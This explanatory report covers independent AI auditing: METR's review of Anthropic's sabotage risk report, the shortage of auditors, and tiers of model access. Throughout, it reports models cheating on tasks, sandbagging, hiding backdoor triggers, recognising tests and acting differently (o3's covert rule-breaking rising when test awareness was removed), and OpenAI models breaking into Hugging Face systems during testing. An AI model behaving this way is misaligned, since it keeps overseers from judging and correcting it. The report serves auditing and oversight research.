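# Independent AI auditors: their capacity, their access to developers, and their freedom to report on it

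## What an AI audit is and how it differs from other tests

In an AI audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check an AI developer's claims about the safety of its models, or how the developer manages their risks. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They test their own models and publish reports on the results, but readers can rarely tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened an unfavourable finding. Company accounts pose a similar problem, so an accountant from another firm usually reads the confidential books and publishes an opinion on them. AI audits follow the same idea, but they are much newer, and what the auditor sees depends largely on what the developer agrees to show.

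People in the field use "audit" and related terms loosely. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes audits "conducted by AI evaluators", while Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports on OpenAI's principles for outside "assessors". This is a problem because a developer that lets outsiders attack its chatbot for two weeks can call the exercise an audit.

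### A definition in two parts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an AI audit. An audit verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, according to the paper, and both parts require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as that a training run used a certain amount of computing power or that a filter blocks the requests the developer says it blocks. Judging practices against standards instead means checking whether the developer met a rule from its own safety policy, from regulation or from good industry practice.

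An auditor can agree with a company's claim about risk and still doubt that the company complied with its own standard. METR, a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in December 2023 and has since done much of the published work of this kind, examined what Anthropic wrote in August 2026 about the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

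Brundage and colleagues are not neutral about auditing. Their paper argues for more of it, and its co-authors include staff of the auditors METR and Apollo Research. The paper is also partly a proposal, since they wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They did count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, which rank how much confidence an audit can justify.

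### Evaluations, red-teaming, internal audits and government tests

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as what share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it.) The result does not show whether the developer described the model's abilities honestly, whether the tested version is the one customers use, or whether the safeguards are adequate for a model that capable. An audit can include evaluations, or repeat some of the developer's own to see whether the results hold, but it must also address those other questions.

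In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs, or chains of small weaknesses, that get past a system's safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one proves much less, because the result depends on the testers' skill and time. Developers have been more willing to promise red-teaming than outside checks of their own tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for third-party replication because it had committed to external red-teaming but not to letting outsiders conduct or audit its benchmarks and its uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

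Internal audit is a function within the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and checks governance, risk management and internal controls. In principle, the team has unrestricted access to company information, which is more than most outsiders can expect. Even if the company hires an outside firm to do the work, the team still serves the company's management and board, and Brundage and colleagues consider it too close to the company to give the public credible assurance by itself.

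A government test is defined by who runs it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Such a test may be only an evaluation, but a public body could also carry out a full audit, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that a separate profession avoids concentrating all oversight of AI in one institution. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of audit regimes in nine industries, want public bodies directly involved in the safety-critical tests that look inside a model, where the information is most sensitive and a lenient auditor could do most harm. They would leave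 checks of governance and security largely to private firms. They base this on finding that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries with more dangerous and less certain risks, but they did not measure whether audits in those industries work better.

### What an auditor may ask to see

Some of the evidence relevant to an audit is inside the model. A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model using a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes text and other material, called training data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output. Researchers can sometimes use activations to infer what the model is detecting,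 such as signs that a scenario is a test.

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An auditor who can compare checkpoints may be able to tell when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Many models also produce reasoning text, or chain-of-thought, before they answer. This text is in more or less ordinary language and can reveal abilities or intentions that the final answer does not.

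Other evidence concerns the company, including its internal deployment of models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own business, either by staff or as an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. It sometimes begins months before the public gets the model, and some models used this way are never released. Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, so tests of the public version can miss the riskier internal use.

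### One audit from start to finish

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a dated account of the dealings between the two organisations.

Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend, was "very low but not negligible". The report considered eight ways this could happen, including hidden flaws in code and tampering with the training data of later models. Anthropic chose the claim and wrote the report. The choice of scope is a developer's first opportunity to limit an audit, because an auditor restricted to certain models or risks may never examine the one that matters.

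No accepted standard for sabotage risk existed, so METR used its own. For each claim, it asked whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It then graded each fault by whether that fault would change the report's main conclusion.

**The evidence.** Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, and a draft critique by one of its own internal teams. METR then asked the company more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees. A developer can refuse to answer a question or provide a document, and the answers can change an auditor's conclusions. METR had worried that some of Anthropic's training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the tasks for this problem. It told METR privately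 that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that staff had done a basic check that those tasks looked no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the problem from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted methodological faults in an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. These faults had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about the report's other experiments.

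METR used measurements, made for other purposes, of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. In those runs it caught the model cheating 19 times, compared with five for its predecessor, though the set-up and detection method differed between the two. A developer can restrict such testing by withholding a model version or allowing too little time, but some of the most telling checks did not require access to the model. Anthropic stated in its report that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model, and found that five of the 16 had at first called it likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have put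 pressure on them.

METR agreed with the main claim but was uncertain about one of the supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It added that it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release, or on a model that never leaves the company, would not have that evidence.

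METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25. Anthropic revised its own report and returned it on March 3, after which METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. Developers have a fair case for seeing a draft first, because auditors make factual mistakes and some flaws are dangerous to publish before they are fixed. According to Constantin, OpenAI asks in its principles for time to fix findings before publication. But a developer can also use this step to cut the auditor's text. Anthropic could demand redactions and could veto METR's review entirely. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded one passage that revealed too much about how Anthropic had changed its training.

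**The published report.** METR released reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the original. Brundage and colleagues want every such report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to list anything the auditor could not examine, including where the developer denied access. How much is made public varies. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared without redactions. Two weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

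### From algorithms to companies

AI auditing grew out of audits of narrower software, such as programs that recognise faces or score applicants. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems during development, producing documents at each stage for a final report. Stein and colleagues draw on that work when they divide any audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. By 2022 Raji and other co-authors were arguing for audits by outsiders. They compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits would not make anyone accountable unless institutions gave third parties a real role.

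General-purpose models led governments to become involved in AI testing. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external testing before release. That November, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a counterpart. Most of the outside work that followed concerned a particular model shortly before its release. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance was still largely confined to narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it covered how the companies were run.

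Brundage and colleagues argue that such testing can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship model while the developer runs a riskier one internally, or test a configuration that the developer changes a week later. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Strong safeguards on the public product do little good if someone can steal the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine a developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

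In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) also set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems for "each company as an entity", and to combine the results into a public picture of the industry. The first trial began in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see their raw reasoning text, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

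## How many auditors there are and how much work they can take on

METR, which ran that trial at four of the largest AI developers, had 35 people in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning about the speed of AI development, so the companies that auditors examine employ at least that many people between them.

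### The organisations that do the work

METR studies AI agents and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and has more recently studied whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff. Its funding comes from donations, plus a small income from advising the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them, which are the small units of text that a model processes and that developers usually charge for. In late 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all.

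Auditing is only part of the work of METR's staff, who also investigate incidents, advise companies on their safety policies and develop new ways of measuring models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on what public models can do, lists eleven contributors, eight of whom are among the 25 technical staff on METR's website. Eight is a large share of the staff for one publication, though they may not have worked on it full-time. METR did not call itself an auditor at first, and said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

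Transluce is a nonprofit AI lab led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In August 2026 its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the behaviour is harder for auditors to spot.

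The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), also a nonprofit, designs standards for audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. The full $13 million would come to about $464,000 per employee per year. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly", so most of those 14 people do not add to the number of available auditors.

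Several specialist firms also test models, including Apollo Research, Irregular and EquiStamp. Consultancies and assurance firms are entering the field, including Accenture's Faculty, Schellman and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary with the prompt.

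Such firms may be most useful for the parts of an audit that concern the company more than the model. Brundage and colleagues also found that outsiders rarely examined these parts before 2026. Stein and colleagues point out that audits of governance and security can draw on mature practices from other industries, whereas tests of models need rarer skills.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models for their governments. The British institute also partners with METR and helps fund it, so the public and nonprofit parts of the field overlap.

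Auditors are hard to count reliably from this information. A count of everyone at these organisations would include AVERI's standards researchers, METR's operations staff and many consultants who have never examined a leading developer. The total would be far smaller if it included only people who have recently audited such a developer using non-public information, and it would depend on which reviews count as audits. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside testers had only ordinary user access, and that only a few received early or privileged access.

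### Too few people with the right skills

Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, says METR would like to be many times larger. She told Business Insider that it can raise the money it needs, but a shortage of talent limits its growth. 金融界 reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to hire. For comparison, a 2024 study by Stein and colleagues put the salary of a cybersecurity analyst in the American nuclear industry at $122,000.

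One reason for the shortage is the range of skills an audit needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need a counterpart for every role on the team that develops a model, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. On this view, an auditor with excellent machine-learning researchers but nobody who understands computer security would have to take the company's security team's word for its work. Stein and colleagues similarly write that testing a model may require experts in biological or nuclear weapons to work out how someone could misuse it, engineers to run it, and social scientists to study its effects on people.

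Chiodo's rule seems too strict for narrow audits. METR could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage supported its conclusions without matching every role at Anthropic. The rule is more convincing for an audit of a whole company, which is what Brundage and colleagues want. Because it concerns the variety of roles rather than the number of people in each, a small auditor could meet it by borrowing specialists through subcontracting or consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But auditors that borrow the same few specialists cannot all work at once.

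New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of whether developers follow their safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. She concludes that there are not enough skilled people to meet those requirements, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the relevant skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told her that very few people can answer either the technical questions or the related questions about corporate governance. Nat Purser of AVERI was more hopeful, calling continuing audits "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

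### Days instead of weeks

Auditors' capacity depends on how much time they get with a model, as well as on staffing. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say how many testers reported this or which developers were responsible, so the article is good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

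Usage limits further reduce how much testing auditors can do in the short time they have. Testers often reach an unreleased model through an API endpoint, a connection that lets their programs send it requests. According to Axios, they often share one endpoint with other testers, and the developer caps how much they can use it. They soon reach the cap and cannot run a large or thorough evaluation before the release. Hiring more people would not help much, because they would have to wait for the same connection.

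The models have also become harder to test quickly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested, so testers need further experiments to find out whether models that behave well in tests would also do so in ordinary use.

One proposal is to start testing models earlier, while they are still being trained. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong goals could already do harm during training or internal tests. Days before the Axios report, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during safety testing. Testing during training would free auditors from the rush before a release, but it would probably increase their total work because they would have several versions of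 each model to examine.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models and software. They found that companies often updated systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. They want auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. That would make audits more useful, but each auditor could serve fewer companies.

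### Expensive tests that stop working

Auditors need computing power to run a model through their tests, and longer tests need more of it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon was doubling every four months in METR's original data. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks are four times as long as today's models can complete would stop being hard enough in eight months.

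METR has responded by adding much longer tasks. A model generally uses more computing power on a longer task, and comparing it with a human also becomes more expensive. If a task takes a skilled person two weeks, each measurement means paying for two weeks of work. For the new tasks, METR has partly relied on estimates of how long people would need, which saves money but makes the results less certain.

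A test is saturated when nearly every model gets a high score on it, so it can no longer show which model is more capable, or by how much. Axios found that many leading models had saturated routine cybersecurity tests. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, said there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the test. Cisco had just built an internal test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

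Replacing a saturated test can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that to do this responsibly his company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the exploit market. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about 15% to 31% of the yearly budget that AVERI was trying to raise. The flaws would also lose much of their value for the test once somebody published them.

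One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it would mean testing a model with unknown hacking abilities on real systems.

### A staffing example

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how the number of auditors depends on the rules they work under. Irwin reports that under an arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR staff were to receive employee-level access, meaning access like that of a developer's own staff who do comparable risk work. Suppose a team of six needs four months to assess one area of risk at one company.

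One team assessing six companies in turn would take two years. By then its first assessment would be 20 months old, and at the pace of METR's original data, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled five times. Assessing all six at once would take 36 people. Under a law like the Massachusetts bill, with evaluations about every four months, they would have to start again as soon as they finished.

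Auditors spend part of an audit waiting, for example while the company answers questions or checks a draft. If they could use that time to work at a second company, 18 people might be enough. But because developers are competitors, a developer or a regulator might forbid anyone who has seen one company's secrets from working at another at the same time, which would bring the total back up to 36.

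The number of auditors needed also depends on how many risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to address four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. With a separate team for each, six companies would need 144 people. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits will need up to a dozen people for a single threat. If every team were that large, the total would double to 288.

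| Assumptions | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| One company, one risk area | 6 |
| Six companies in turn, one risk area, over two years | 6 |
| Six companies at once, each auditor serving two | 18 |
| Six companies at once, no auditor serving two | 36 |
| The same, with four risk areas | 144 |
| The same, with twelve people per team instead of six | 288 |

METR's 25 listed technical staff could fill four teams of six, leaving one person for all its other work. A ban that applied to whole organisations would be even harder to satisfy, because METR could then work at only one company at a time, however many people it hired. Six companies would need six separate auditors. Under such a ban, METR could not have run its trial at four companies in early 2026.

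The example leaves out managers, holidays and the time it takes to develop new methods, so the real numbers could be higher. They could also be lower, because teams can reuse tests and one person may be able to cover more than one kind of risk. Stein and colleagues reached a similar scale by looking at how many people public bodies employ to oversee other high-risk industries and adjusting for the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They concluded that a government closely involved in AI audits might need hundreds of staff. They call this a rough first estimate and note that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

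### Signs of growth

The field is attracting people and money. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would join METR. A recruit like him already understands how a developer works and needs little training. But his move also takes someone away from a team that was trying to make models safer from inside the company. Hiring from developers also raises questions about conflicts of interest. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of AI companies, as well as foundations and an insurance business.

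Demand may also bring in new kinds of auditor. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, and that the alternatives include businesses and start-ups that already do evaluations. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Developers have the necessary experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems once. But competitors have a stake in the results, and Curi notes that some people think the rivalry makes the idea unlikely to work. Members of Congress are considering another stopgap. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that her planned bill would have the government do some of the work while independent auditors build up their capacity.

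Organisations in the field have also set up the AI Evaluator Forum, which Brundage and colleagues count among the promising developments of 2025. Common methods could save each organisation from developing its own, though the forum does not itself add auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation for auditors, so that the field can grow quickly without letting in people who do poor work.

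AI can take over some auditing tasks. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a developer to share directly, and want software to monitor deployed systems continuously for changes in behaviour. METR uses its free tokens partly for its own engineering. Models are strongest at work such as coding, where a program can check the result, and audits involve a good deal of such work.

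AI models have been much less useful at deciding what to test. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This was one set of experiments, and models are improving fast, but for now AI seems more likely to help auditors run their tests than to replace the people who design and interpret them.

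### What money can and cannot buy

More money would help auditors most directly with computing power and new tests. A well-funded auditor could run longer evaluations, pay people to do the comparison tasks, and buy unpublished software flaws if it was willing to deal with the exploit market. It would also depend less on free tokens from the companies it examines.

Money would help with staffing too, but more slowly. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who describes it and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Together with Barnes's comments on hiring, this suggests that METR lacks people more than funds. Newer organisations may be in a different position, as AVERI was still looking for $5.5 million in January. Higher salaries can draw experts away from developers, but the total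 number of experts grows only as more people train, and funding for training will take time to have an effect.

Auditors cannot simply buy more time with a model, because the developer decides when to provide it, when to release it and how many requests to allow. Chan told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods, the limited connections and the cost of tests to this. Voluntary access explains the first two well, since a developer could delay a release or lift the cap if it had to. It explains the cost less well, because even if the law guaranteed access, zero-days would still be expensive and longer tasks would still use more computing power, though the law could make developers pay.

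Some audits also need methods that do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on existing tests may only mean that the model was trained to pass them. Donors can fund research into better methods, but they cannot know when it will succeed.

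## Kinds of access and what each allows an auditor to check

Auditors can't use even a good method without the material it requires, and that material is of several kinds. An auditor could truthfully report having "access" after getting only a week to read a model's activations, or after receiving hundreds of internal documents without ever meeting the people who wrote them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about the model, and time separately. It divides access to the model into three levels of depth. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each piece of output text was. It also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further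 on the auditor's own examples. White-box access is full access to activations and to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change its output.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. Each includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Black-box model access and minimal information | Grey-box model access and substantial information | White-box model access and comprehensive information |
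| Model | Queries, checkpoints, versions without safety training, chain-of-thought, a switch for the input and output filters | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor sets, full access to the filters |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, included dual-use topics, the model specification, subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets, how staff selected the data, safety protections |
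| Deployment | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Non-public configurations of tools and data, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts, analysis of how well safeguards work |
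| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues aim to match the three levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that others may interpret the code differently. On their reading, AL1 is the minimum, but developers have often provided less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had about 20 working days for its 2026 trial, from February 16 to March 16, but it was assessing four developers at once. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside auditor had tried white-box access on a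 closed model, though the researchers thought developers could clearly provide AL2.

Researchers don't all use the labels in the table the same way. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain-of-thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. An auditor's report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor had access to. Charnock and colleagues also leave out access to staff. Brundage and colleagues include it, listing interviews, informal conversations, attendance at meetings and walkthroughs of how work is done.

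### Claims that each kind of access can test

**Depth.** Suppose a developer claims that nobody has planted a backdoor in its model, meaning a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase, that makes it misbehave. An auditor cannot try every phrase, but *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes methods that search for triggers using gradients, which ordinary queries do not reveal. These methods can make the claim more credible but cannot prove it. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would remain very hard to find through queries even if the auditor had the whole training dataset, so one kind of access does not simply replace another.

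**Versions without safeguards.** A "helpful-only" version of a model has not been trained to refuse requests. An auditor can use it to check a developer's claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. The public version might refuse to answer whether or not it has that knowledge, so a refusal does not confirm the claim. The helpful-only version also shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

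**Checkpoints.** An auditor with access to earlier checkpoints can test a claim that a model's low score on a dangerous task is not due to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that Anthropic looked for sandbagging in that model by examining cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later checkpoints. Anthropic found nothing worrying, but conceded that subtle sandbagging could easily escape such a check. An outsider with only the final model could not have repeated this check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses checkpoints of the open model Olmo to trace when the model became aware of being tested. It finds that this awareness was already present after the first stage of training, grew when the model then learned from example answers, and stayed stable after that.

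**Training data and records.** Developers sometimes say that they removed dangerous material before training. A model's poor answers on the subject do not confirm this, because the model may be refusing or the auditor may have asked badly. Training records can also show whether a developer rewarded or penalised a model for what its reasoning text contains, which may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, includes among the company's disclosures that training had exposed the chain-of-thought to such pressure "quite a lot". An auditor could not have established that from the model's answers.

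**Internal documents and logs.** An auditor needs release checklists and decision records to check whether a company followed its own procedure before a launch, and records of computing power use to check whether it trained a large model without disclosing it. Without these documents, the auditor has to rely on the company's assurances. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports, METR could have made the comparison itself.

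**Staff.** Access to staff can help an auditor check whether employees follow written policies and whether a safety team can delay a launch in practice, which the policies alone do not show. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

METR's sabotage review supports a weaker version of this. Anthropic's answers eased a concern about training tasks that the documents had not resolved, but METR noticed the changed survey answers by comparing two documents. An auditor can find a contradiction in documents without anyone's help, and can also check interviews against them, which is useful because employees may want their company to look good. Chiodo is more persuasive about very large collections of files, where an outsider may not know which ones matter.

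**Time.** Auditors need the most time to check a claim that nobody could get a model to do something dangerous, even with serious effort. Charnock and colleagues say that auditors with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build special tools or rerun tests that failed. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card on one such case. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on January 24 and 26, 2026, and Anthropic published the system card in February. Apollo found no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little "without substantial further experiments".

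### The case for white-box access

The argument that black-box access is not enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). Most of the paper's reasons concern the limits of asking a model questions. No one can test every possible input, so the results depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. An auditor who sees only the final output cannot study the model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the test can also change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

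Evaluation awareness has since become the main reason for giving auditors white-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues for it from three premises.

The first premise is that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research cites the system cards of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, all of which report that the model speculated about being in a test. *Scheming research*, Apollo's summary of its assessments, reports that Muse Spark did so at the highest rate Apollo had seen by May 2026. These remarks show that models suspect tests, but not how often the suspicion is right. If a model suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would have less reason to behave differently there.

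A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic accepts this possibility in its own research. Apollo and OpenAI tested it by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measuring how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so the two effects are hard to compare in size, but in both cases o3 took covert actions more often when its reasoning did not mention a test.

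Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) warn that experiments of this type could be unreliable if models detect that someone has inserted or edited their earlier text. The effect also seems to depend on what kind of test a model infers it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links different interpretations of the test to different behaviour, and recommends reporting each interpretation separately because a single overall rate can mislead.

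The third premise is that outputs, including the reasoning text, may not reveal the problem. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes, small programs that look for signs of a particular concept in a model's activations. According to Apollo, in 6.5% of cases Anthropic found evaluation awareness that did not appear in the model's text, and in 0.8% it found awareness that did. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of this awareness. Probes can make mistakes, for instance by reacting to artificial-sounding language. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found, in six open models, that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes.

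If all three premises hold, a dangerous model could look safe in a black-box test, and the auditor would have no way to tell. Apollo therefore wants auditors to be able to read a model's raw chain-of-thought, inspect its activations, fine-tune it, test versions with fewer safeguards, and steer it by changing its activations while it runs. Anthropic used steering to suppress signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some kinds of misaligned behaviour increase. In general, Apollo thinks outside auditors should get whatever access a company's internal testers used, unless the company can show that the auditors do not need it.

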